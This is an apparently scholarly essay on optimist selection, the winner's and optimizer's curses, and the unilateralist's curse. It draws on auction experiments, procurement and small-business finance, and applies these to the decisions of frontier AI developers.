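# Do the most optimistic win and enter? Evidence from oil leases, start-ups, megaprojects and drug development, and its bearing on frontier AI

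## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Optimist selection occurs when the people who go ahead with an uncertain venture are, on average, those who judged it too favourably. Suppose a town invites five contractors to bid for a bridge repair and takes the lowest price. The cost depends on the state of the piers under water, which nobody knows beforehand, so the contractors' estimates differ. The contractor who thinks the piers are sound bids lowest and gets the job. If the five firms have similar crews and equipment, the repair would have cost any of them about the same, so the winner most likely bid lowest because its estimate was too low.

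Economists say that such a contract has a common value, meaning that the prize is worth the same to every bidder, though bidders estimate it differently. The winner's curse is the loss or disappointment of a winning bidder who did not allow for the fact that winning implies a high estimate of the prize (or, for a contractor, a low estimate of the cost). Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a harsher version, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner may still make a profit, but a smaller one than the bid assumed. Optimist selection therefore predicts that the results of those who act will fall short of their forecasts, but it does not by itself predict that they will lose money, let alone that the venture was a mistake.

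Selection can favor overestimates even without an auction. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that an agent who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overrated its chances than underrated them. Random errors are enough to produce this effect, even if everyone's estimates are unbiased.

People make the claim about frontier AI developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies are few and each decides for itself whether to press on, informed people disagree about where this leads, and the harm would reach others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*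 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers, governments and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks. These are the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of groups to take a harmful action too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the idea to AI and fear that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. The essay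 *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone usually does harm, which is a separate question from whether those who act underrated the harm.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Much of the evidence comes from research on overconfidence, which can mean three different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, explain them with a quiz. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance or prospects are better than they are, as when a student who got three out of ten answers right believes she got five. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when she guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat it. Overprecision is being too certain. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer to questions such as the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow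 that fewer than half contain it.

Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overrate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. Both patterns reverse on easy tasks. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less. After a surprisingly hard quiz, their estimates of their own scores therefore stay too close to what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others' scores stay closer still. So one kind of overconfidence is poor evidence for another. In *Overconfidence*, Collins gives the example that drivers rating themselves above average does not show that an executive overrated the prospects of a disastrous merger.

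A forecast may also reflect wishful thinking, which concerns the outcome and need not involve one's own ability. Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, asked 125 people for the chances of drawing white balls from a jar. In one treatment, white balls brought a better chance of a side payment. In another, each correct answer to an IQ question added a white ball to the jar. They counted a rise in a person's stated chances above his own baseline for the same jar as optimism in the first treatment and as overconfidence in the second. The two tended to occur in the same people, and an analysis that ignored optimism misclassified 30% of the observations as under- or overconfident. A founder who gives her firm a 90% chance of success may overrate her skill or may be swayed by how much she wants the firm to succeed, and the usual survey question cannot separate these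 explanations.

### Four explanations for one record of losses

Optimist selection can make ventures of some kind keep disappointing the people who undertake them in two ways. The first is selection on error, where the highest of several noisy estimates is chosen and is too high on average even if no estimator is biased. The second is sorting by disposition, where habitually optimistic people choose risky activities more often than others do. With selection on error, a different firm makes the big mistake each time, whereas a habitually optimistic person stays optimistic from one venture to the next. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the research group AI Impacts applies the idea of sorting to its own subject, arguing that people who start out hopeful about progress in AI seem likelier to enter the field, so experts' dates for human-level AI are probably too early.

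The remaining explanations, misreporting and incentives, do not require optimism. In misreporting, forecasters publish a forecast they know is too favourable in order to win approval or money. To an outsider, this can look the same as sincere optimism. Rendall and colleagues face this difficulty with American claims that China is racing towards superintelligence. They write that some of the people making the claim probably believe it, and that others may be exaggerating it on purpose.

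Incentives can lead people to go ahead with a project even when their beliefs are accurate and their forecasts honest, because going ahead benefits them personally. A manager who shares in the gains but leaves the losses to shareholders has reason to gamble with their money. Limited liability gives owners a similar reason to gamble. Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2004), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, show that it leads firms in financial trouble to bid more aggressively than healthy ones, so the likely winner is a firm at high risk of bankruptcy. *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* shows that replacing the auction would not remove the problem, because any workable way of awarding the contract favours financially weaker bidders when the buyer cannot fully observe their finances. Ganuza and Gomez (2014), in *Procurement and Accidents*, extend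 the analysis to projects that may injure outsiders, where a firm has less reason to take care because damages cannot exceed what it owns.

Buyers of long shots can also lose money most of the time without having overestimated what they bought. Thaler quotes a complaint that most books sold to publishers at auction fail to earn back their advances, but adds in a footnote that this need not be a winner's curse if sales are skewed enough. Suppose a publisher pays $100,000 for each of ten books. If nine bring in $40,000 each and the tenth brings in $1 million, the publisher loses money on nine books but makes $360,000 overall. Some people also like long shots enough to knowingly accept a loss on average for a small chance of a very large gain.

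Losses alone reveal little, as the town's bridge repairs show. Suppose the town awards a hundred repairs over the years, with an average cost of $10 million and an average winning bid of $9.5 million. The winning bidders lose an average of $500,000 per job. At least four different histories could have produced that loss.

- Five firms make unbiased estimates for each job, with a typical error (standard deviation) of $0.6 million. The lowest of five such estimates averages about $9.3 million, and the firm adds $0.2 million for profit.
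- The firms' estimates hardly vary by chance, but one builder always expects things to go smoothly. He puts every repair at $9.3 million, adds the same margin and wins, while more cautious builders take other work.
- The winning firm's branch manager knows that the repair will cost $10 million and tells head office $9.3 million, because head office turns down jobs that show no profit.
- Everyone knows that a repair will cost either $8 million or $12 million, with equal chances, and the winner is a firm with nothing left to lose. At a price of $9.5 million its owners gain $1.5 million if the job goes well. If it goes badly the firm folds, and its creditors and the town absorb the $2.5 million. The gamble is worth $0.75 million on average to the owners, though the job as a whole loses half a million.

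An auditor who had only the average price and the average cost could not tell which of these histories had occurred, and the remedies differ. The remedy for honest error is bid shading. A buyer shades by bidding below its own estimate, to allow for what winning would reveal, and a contractor shades by asking for more. If all five firms added $0.7 million instead of $0.2 million, the average loss would disappear, but this would not stop a branch manager from lying. For the firm with nothing to lose, Calveras and colleagues recommend surety bonds, which are third-party guarantees that cover the town if the contractor defaults. In their model, these bonds make abnormally low bids less of a problem and sometimes eliminate them.

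### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the explanations, and a body of evidence supports the claim about optimists to the extent that it answers them:

1. Are entrants more optimistic than non-entrants?
2. Are they more optimistic than the facts warrant?
3. Does the optimism cause the entry or the win?
4. Does it survive learning, bid shading and the exit of losers?

Comparing entrants with non-entrants is hard because people who considered a venture and stayed out leave few records. Auctions are a partial exception, since losing bids are often recorded. Even if entrants were much more optimistic than non-entrants, that would not show they were mistaken, because they may have known more.

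Because optimists are sometimes right, their forecasts have to be compared with outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The gap alone does not show which group judged the odds better. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated either, so this test needs many ventures, and a great many where a few large successes make up for many failures. Researchers also cannot always infer error from how people rank themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reviews the objection that more than half of a group can place themselves in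 the top half while each reasons sensibly from limited information, in which case their overconfidence would be only apparent.

Evidence about causation depends on when confidence is measured. Collins remarks that stories of downfall through overconfidence seldom rest on measurements made before the fall. Measurements made after a decision can also mislead, because people may talk themselves into liking what they have chosen. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* sets out the selection account's more specific prediction that people overrate the option they will choose before they choose it. In four studies, students and managers behaved in ways consistent with overlooking this link between overrating an option and choosing it.

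Other motives can also look like optimism. Protte had participants vote on whether a knowledge test or a lottery should decide who got a bonus. Nearly three-quarters preferred the test, which looks like overplacement, but a liking for control was among their motives. In AI, the competing motive is the race itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would hurt all competitors equally. The catastrophe term is the same in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when each compares waiting with deploying, however large it is. A company in that position would deploy even if it were deeply pessimistic about safety. The winner-takes-all assumption is strong, but people inside the industry describe a milder form of the same pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI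 companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Thaler notes that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because they will adjust their bids to allow for it. Real bidders may learn to do this from experience, or the market may remove those who do not. Construction managers in one set of laboratory auctions fell for the curse as badly as students did, although real firms that did so regularly would soon go bankrupt. The experimenters concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but did not help in the laboratory. So experienced firms may avoid an error that appears in experiments, but their habits may not protect them when they enter a new industry.

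### Optimistic about what?

A person can be optimistic about a venture's technical success, its profit, its safety, or the skill of those running it relative to rivals. A contractor may correctly expect a bridge to stand but wrongly expect it to make a profit. Being too optimistic about technical success, profit or safety is overestimation, while being too optimistic about one's standing among rivals is overplacement. Given Moore and Healy's results, there is no reason to expect the two to increase or decrease together.

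AI developers can be optimistic about the technology's benefits without being optimistic about its safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he has elsewhere put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Part of his case for building the technology at all is that if careful companies abstain, authoritarian powers may build it instead. A company could judge the danger soberly and still overrate itself relative to those rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also backed a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose vision of AI's future is more optimistic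 according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), has resisted a coordinated slowdown. All three run companies that build advanced AI, so running one does not by itself show that someone is optimistic about safety. How fast they want to go may be a better sign, though three executives are a very small sample.

People who are optimistic about the technology can also fear its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. On those figures, a developer who overestimates how quickly AI will advance has some reason to overestimate the danger too.

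## How unbiased estimates produce overoptimistic winners

Suppose several firms estimate the value of the same prize, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of s. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within s of the true value. The firm with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high. With five firms, it is too low only if all five estimates are too low, which happens one time in 32.

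In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) report that when errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two estimates, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. If the prize is worth $100 million and the standard deviation is $20 million, the winner's estimate averages about $111 million against one rival, $123 million against four and $131 million against nine.

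Each extra firm raises the winner's average overestimate by less than the one before. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which the error reaches about 2s only with 30 estimates. The quality of the estimates matters more, because the winner's error is proportional to s. Going from five firms to ten raises the average overestimate from $23 million to $31 million, but doubling s with five firms raises it to $47 million. The winner's overestimate should therefore be largest where nobody can estimate well.

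### When everyone reads the same research

Real estimates are seldom independent. Firms bidding for the same tract may rely on the same geological survey, and their experts may have learned the same methods. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each error has a part that all the firms share, with variance rs², and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part moves every estimate up or down by the same amount, so it doesn't affect who wins. The private parts determine the winner, and their standard deviation is s√(1 − r), so the winner's expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − r). For the five firms above, it falls from $23 million to about $16 million when r is 0.5, $7 million when r is 0.9, and zero when r is 1.

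The shared error remains, with a standard deviation of s√r, or $14 million when r is 0.5 and $19 million when r is 0.9. It averages out over many unrelated prizes, but on any one prize it shifts every firm's estimate in the same direction. If the common research was too pessimistic, even the highest estimate may be too low. With five firms, the chance of the highest estimate being too low is 1 in 6 when r is 0.5, compared with 1 in 32 when their errors are independent. If the research was too optimistic, the firms that stayed out may have overestimated the prize as well.

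So actors who read the same research may agree closely and all be wrong, which makes their agreement weak evidence of accuracy. Comparing entrants with non-entrants would show only a small difference in optimism and would not reveal the error that both groups share. If a venture happens only once, there is also no later prize on which the shared error could go the other way.

### Shading the bid

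A rational bidder asks what the prize is worth if her estimate is the highest. Thaler points out that when there are more rivals, she must bid closer to her estimate to beat them, but she also has reason to bid lower, because beating more rivals is stronger evidence that she overestimated the prize.

Both effects appear in the equilibrium of a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, no firm could do better by changing its bidding rule, given the others' rules. Suppose errors are independent and follow a bell curve with s at $20 million, and each firm knows nothing about the prize beyond its own estimate. Each firm then bids its estimate minus a fixed amount.

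| Number of firms | Winner's average overestimate ($ million) | Amount each firm subtracts ($ million) | Winner's average profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 35 | 24 |
| 5 | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 | 4 |

Firms shade less as their number rises from two to five, because competition dominates, and more as it rises from five to ten, because the need to correct for the winner's overestimate dominates. Whatever the number of firms, the one with the highest estimate still wins, and its estimate is still too high by the full amount in the second column. It makes a profit because its bid allowed for the error. In equilibrium, selection on error therefore causes no average loss, so an industry's healthy profits do not show that it is free of such selection. Testing for it would require comparing the firms' original estimates with what the prizes turned out to be worth.

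Shading also protects only the firm that does it. If one of the five firms subtracts $31 million from its estimate and the other four bid their full estimates, the careful firm will hardly ever win, since its estimate would have to be $31 million above everyone else's. It keeps its money, and the prize goes to a firm that overpays. In an auction, the overpaying firm bears that loss. If the prize were the right to do something dangerous to everybody, the careful firm's restraint would do very little to reduce the danger.

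### The optimizer's curse

The same thing can happen to a single decision-maker. A company that ranks ten projects by estimated value and funds the top one will on average be disappointed, even if its analysts are unbiased. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse, and the transport economists Eliasson and Fosgerau use similar reasoning to explain cost overruns.

The projects need not be equally good, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which may not be the truly best one. The picked project's estimate is at least as high as the best project's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the estimates are unbiased, the best project's overestimate averages zero, so the picked project's averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be independent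 or to follow a bell curve.

Disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were equally spaced. According to their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.85s when the options are equally good, 0.54s when they are one s apart and 0.21s when they are two s apart. Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper gave only 0.22s for options one s apart, and so understated how long the problem lasts. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but can still expect to get a good deal less than estimated.

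Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a project before analysing it. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the analysts' errors also have a standard deviation of $20 million, the prior and the estimate deserve equal weight, and an estimate of $130 million becomes $115 million. In general, the corrected figure is

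m + (x − m) × t² / (t² + s²),

where x is the estimate, m and t are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and s is the standard deviation of the error. If the prior is right, the corrected figure is the average true value of all projects that would receive such an estimate. Picking the project with the highest corrected figure then brings no disappointment on average, because the pick depends only on information that the figures already take into account.

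The correction can also change which project wins. Suppose a more careful study, with an error of $10 million, estimates a second project at $125 million. Its corrected value is $120 million, which is higher than the corrected value of the project estimated at $130 million. A company that ranks projects by raw estimates will tend to choose those whose estimates have the largest errors.

The remedy requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks, "Where do you get these pdf's?" Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised the same difficulty. With many similar projects, analysts can estimate the prior from the projects themselves, which statisticians call hierarchical modelling. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later used this method. For example, a company that has drilled 500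 wells can learn how much to discount its geologists' estimates. But when a company attempts something for the first time, it has to choose a prior by judgment, and that judgment may be as optimistic as the estimate it is supposed to correct.

People who rank dangers can fall for the optimizer's curse too. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who estimates the chance that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity and then picks out the worst. Only about two-thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth, and in the median run the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of 60,000. titotal calls this result highly uncertain, and it depends heavily on an assumed distribution in which nearly all threats are tiny. We can't check that assumption against data, because humanity has never gone extinct.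 Someone who starts out thinking a few large threats are likely need not accept a factor anywhere near 60,000. Still, it is plausible that people who choose which danger to work on by comparing rough estimates tend to overrate the one they choose, much as the boldest developers may underrate the danger of their technology.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor must outbid the others to win an auction, but in the unilateralist's curse she only has to believe that a project does more good than harm to go ahead with it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, V is the project's true value to everyone, and F(x) is the probability that an actor's error in estimating V is below x. If V is negative, an actor wrongly judges the project worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N independent actors does so is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

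If a harmful project has a true value of −s, an actor will think it worthwhile only if their error exceeds +s, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five independent actors all judge it correctly is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten actors, that chance is 82%. Shared research makes errors correlated, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 41% for five actors and 54% for ten.

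Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why groups often judge better than individuals. Adding people makes the average judgment more accurate because independent errors tend to cancel, but it makes the highest judgment less accurate. When anyone can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the highest judgment. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

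In small groups, the curse matters mainly when there is real doubt about whether a project is good or bad. With five actors and a true value of −3s, the chance that anyone goes ahead is below 1%. At −0.1s the chance is 95%, but the average loss is only about 0.1s. The average loss is greatest, at nearly 0.6s, for a moderately bad project with a true value of around −s.

The objection is much weaker for large groups. At −2s each actor is right 98% of the time, so there seems to be little real doubt, but in a group of a hundred there is still a 90% chance that someone proceeds. The objection is also weaker when s is large, because even a very harmful project may then be only one or two standard deviations below zero. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects s to be large for small risks of enormous disasters. People have little data on such disasters and must rely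 on models, so their conclusions vary widely. The objection is stronger for frontier AI because there are few developers, but weaker because AI experts disagree widely. Its strength also depends heavily on whether the developers' own errors are independent.

When a project is good, the ability to act alone makes it more likely to go ahead. At a true value of +s, a single actor would wrongly reject the project 16% of the time, but the chance that all five would reject it is about 1 in 10,000. Restraining unilateral action therefore stops good projects as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best compromise for projects that are as likely to be good as bad, with true values that vary as much as the errors. A lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of two actors should require an estimate above 0.54s, and each of four an estimate above s. As in bid shading,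 each actor asks what the project is worth if all the others have decided against it, and the method fails if one member of the group ignores it. Pooling information or taking a majority vote would also work in their model, as would letting one person decide, even if chosen by an arbitrary rule such as height, provided everyone else complies.

If any one actor can block a project, the bias is reversed, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, though some of these reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes about the common good.

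*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, based on history. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. They reply that people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the suppression. Tubman and Schindler also fit the model poorly, because it concerns people who share a goal but disagree about whether a project will achieve it, and their opponents did not share their goals.

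Armstrong thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist whose software flags a promising malaria drug as possibly harmful should still pass it on, since later trials are meant to catch side effects. An entrepreneur may be wrong to expect success, but society gains from having many people try. Armstrong worries more about extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. This distinction seems right, because overoptimism at the first step does limited harm if someone with different incentives checks the later steps and the person who made the mistake bears most of the harm.

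Deciding who belongs to the group is also a problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they earlier judged it a bad idea. A vote among those who can act leaves these people out. If five companies can build a dangerous machine and ten others declined to try because they feared it, most of the five may favour going ahead even though most of the fifteen would not.

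### Lasting differences of opinion and temperament

So far, each firm's errors have been independent from one prize to the next. Suppose instead that half of the variance in the five firms' estimates comes from temperament, which stays the same across auctions. In a single auction, the winner still overestimates the $100 million prize by $23 million on average. But about $12 million of this is lasting optimism, so the same firm will overestimate the next prize by about $12 million on average, across wins and losses. If all the errors were independent, its expected error on the next prize would be zero. An observer who follows the same firms over several auctions can therefore distinguish sorting by disposition from selection on error.

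In Van den Steen's model, people hold different opinions before they see any evidence but otherwise reason correctly, and they tend to overrate whatever they choose. Bid shading doesn't correct this, because a bidder who thinks a rival's low estimate reflects a wrong view of the world, rather than evidence she lacks, has no reason to lower her own, even if she knows she is the most optimistic competitor.

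Experience may not correct him either. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, shows that such people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which hinders learning. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011), people rely too heavily on the sources whose accuracy they overrate, and their excess certainty tends to grow as information accumulates. Lemoine (2025), however, finds that rational people misjudge their own ability on average, but may become either overconfident or underconfident depending on how predictable the results of their efforts are.

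de Meza and Southey (1996), in *The borrower's curse*, apply sorting by disposition to small businesses. In their model, excessive optimists dominate new entrants, while banks are well informed. An invented example shows how this can work. A woman with a job paying $100,000 considers a one-year venture that needs $100,000 of outside money. It will bring in $300,000 if it goes well and $60,000 if it goes badly, and the true odds are even. A bank that knows the odds breaks even by asking for $140,000 back, and taking whatever there is if the venture goes badly. The founder can then expect $80,000, so a realist would keep her job. An optimist who puts the chance of success at 80% expects $128,000 and starts the business.

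She will also prefer a loan to selling shares. Investors who know the odds would want about 56% of the business for their $100,000. She thinks the remaining 44% is worth $112,000, less than she expects to keep with the loan. Both are in fact worth $80,000. De Meza and Southey argue that excessive optimism among entrants can explain why small firms fail so often and rely on banks more than on shareholders. Consistent with this, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues later found in *Curb your enthusiasm* (2019) that business owners who were more optimistic while still employees went on to earn less.

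In the example the bank breaks even and the founder bears the whole cost of her optimism, so a lender's accounts would show nothing wrong. Governments often treat a bank's refusal to lend as a reason to support more lending, but Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers argue in *Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy* that the opposite policy may be justified if the applicants are too optimistic.

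## Laboratory auctions: do bidders allow for the curse?

Business records seldom show whether companies lower their bids enough to avoid the winner's curse, because outsiders rarely see the companies' original estimates and may wait years to learn what the item was worth. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter knows the item's value and records every bid.

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment of this kind, with 419 MBA students in twelve classes. Each class bid in four sealed-bid auctions for collections of pennies, nickels or paper clips, with a stated price for each clip. Every collection was worth $8, but the students did not know this. The highest bidder paid their bid and received $8. Students also estimated the value of each collection, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate, and gave a range they were 90% sure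 contained the true value.

The average estimate was only $5.13, so the students as a group were too pessimistic. But the average winning bid was $10.01, and the average winner lost $2.01. If the collections had been worth only the average estimate, the average loss would have been $4.88. A group that undervalues a prize on average can still include someone who overpays for it, so we can infer little about the people who go ahead from evidence that people in their industry are cautious on average.

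The students shaded their bids, with a student whose estimate was a dollar higher bidding only about 53 cents more. But they hardly allowed for their own uncertainty, since widening the 90% range by a dollar lowered a bid by just three cents. The number of rivals, which varied from 3 to 25, made no detectable difference.

A few extremely high bids raised the averages considerably. Bazerman and Samuelson averaged the winning bid over every group of the right size that a class could have formed, rather than dividing the class into actual groups, so one student's very high bid could win in many of those groups. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the average winning bid was below $8. The students also heard no results until the end, so they had no chance to learn from them.

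### Auctions with feedback

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied people who had already taken part in at least one experiment of this kind. The prize has a value drawn at random from a known range. Each bidder receives a private signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of that value. If the distance is $15, a bidder with a signal of $200 knows that the prize is worth between $185 and $215, and a bid of $185 cannot lose money. The highest signal is too high by an average of $9 with four bidders and $11.25 with seven, so bidders must subtract at least that much from their signals to break even. In equilibrium they subtract nearly the full $15. After each auction everyone sees all the bids, all the signals and the true value. Losses come out of a starting cash balance, and anyone who runs out of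 cash has to stop.

Because chance determines the signals, nobody can have a high estimate just because they are optimistic by temperament. The design guarantees that the auction favours bidders whose signals are too high, and it tests whether people correct for this when they bid.

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) compares results for bidders with different amounts of experience. The accuracy of the signals varied between experiments, so each profit is best compared with the equilibrium profit beside it.

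| Experience | Bidders per auction | Winner's average profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −$1.32 | $5.01 |
| None | 7 | −$3.75 | $2.76 |
| At least one earlier experiment | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| At least one earlier experiment | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Overbidding was widespread among beginners. In another set of experiments, 59% of all bids and 82% of winning bids were too high to break even on average, and about 41% of participants went bankrupt.

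The middle rows come from the 1986 study. Bidders who had learned to make a profit in small groups stopped making one in large groups, where the share of winning bids above the break-even level rose from 19% to 54%. The average loss of $0.54 could be due to chance, but the gap between it and the equilibrium profit is too large to be. These bidders raised their bids in response to the added competition but overlooked the need for a larger correction for the curse.

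Kagel and Levin also tried announcing the lowest signal to everyone. In equilibrium this should have raised the seller's revenue by $1.78 per auction in the large groups, because most bidders would learn that the prize was worth more than they had cautiously assumed. Revenue instead fell by $1.79, which suggests that the announcement made overoptimistic bidders lower their estimates. Open auctions with rising prices also reveal rivals' doubts, since bidders can see when others drop out. Among beginners in groups of seven, the average loss was $1.80 in open auctions, about half the loss in sealed-bid ones.

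### Could the losses be deliberate?

The economists Hansen and Lott objected that bidders with little cash had good reason to gamble because they had little to lose. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all their bidders had too much cash for gambling to be profitable. In their simulations, a bidder with $4.50 could not profit by departing from the equilibrium bid, even when signals could be wrong by $30, and 48 of the 50 bidders always had at least $4.50. Gambling should also have been most tempting in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but people overbid more in large groups.

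According to Kagel and Levin's survey, Lind and Plott tested the objection directly by making participants agree to work off any debts through photocopying and errands, and still found much the same overbidding. Holt and Sherman ruled out the possibility that people overbid because they enjoy winning.

People make a similar mistake when they have no rivals. Thaler describes an exercise in which a company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its present owners, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the value, and they accept any offer that covers it. Most people offer between $50 and $75. The owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. When they accept, it is therefore worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average. When 69 MBA students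 played twenty rounds for money and saw the result after each, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

In an auction, bidders can lose money both because their estimates differ and because they bid poorly given those estimates. Koch and Penczynski report that Charness, Levin and Schmeidler (2014) separated the two causes by giving all bidders the same public information, and found that both mattered. People can therefore form different estimates even when they have done the same research.

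Overbidding depends on the kind of uncertainty bidders face. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) compared ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which a probability was uncertain instead of a value. People overbid substantially when the value was uncertain but bid close to equilibrium when the probability was. Laboratory results about uncertain values may therefore not apply equally to a venture whose main uncertainty is whether it will work.

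### Construction executives

These results come from students, who may bid differently from professionals. To test this, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, recruited executives from local construction companies with an average of more than twenty years in the industry. The lowest bidder won the right to supply an item of uncertain cost, as in the bridge example.

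In 24 auctions with four bidders, the winning executive lost an average of $1.01, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned a profit of $5.42. Students in similar auctions lost $0.37. Two-thirds of the winning bids in both groups were too low to break even on average. With seven bidders, the executives correctly raised their bids, but only slightly, and their losses grew. When costs were uncertain by up to $12 either way, the average loss rose from $0.57 with four bidders to $1.98 with seven.

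The experiment is well known, but its evidence is limited. Only five executives took part, so two students joined them in the groups of seven, and the executives' average loss in auctions with four bidders was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment gives little reason to think that professionals are immune to the curse, but it cannot show that they are as prone to it as students.

Dyer and colleagues rejected the idea that the executives were not trying. The executives asked sensible questions, such as "What is my overhead at this time?", their bids followed their signals, and each could have made nearly $100 in three hours by bidding at equilibrium. They may be better protected from the curse in their own industry. There, a firm with idle crews can afford to bid less than a busy one, so the lowest bidder may be the firm that most needs the work rather than the one that most underestimated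 the cost. A builder who bids too low can also recover some of the loss by renegotiating or by charging for changes to the plans. Dyer and colleagues also point to the trade-specific rules of thumb mentioned earlier. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and they rest partly on conversations with people in the industry. Everyone interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money, so the protection is incomplete.

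### Learning or bankruptcy?

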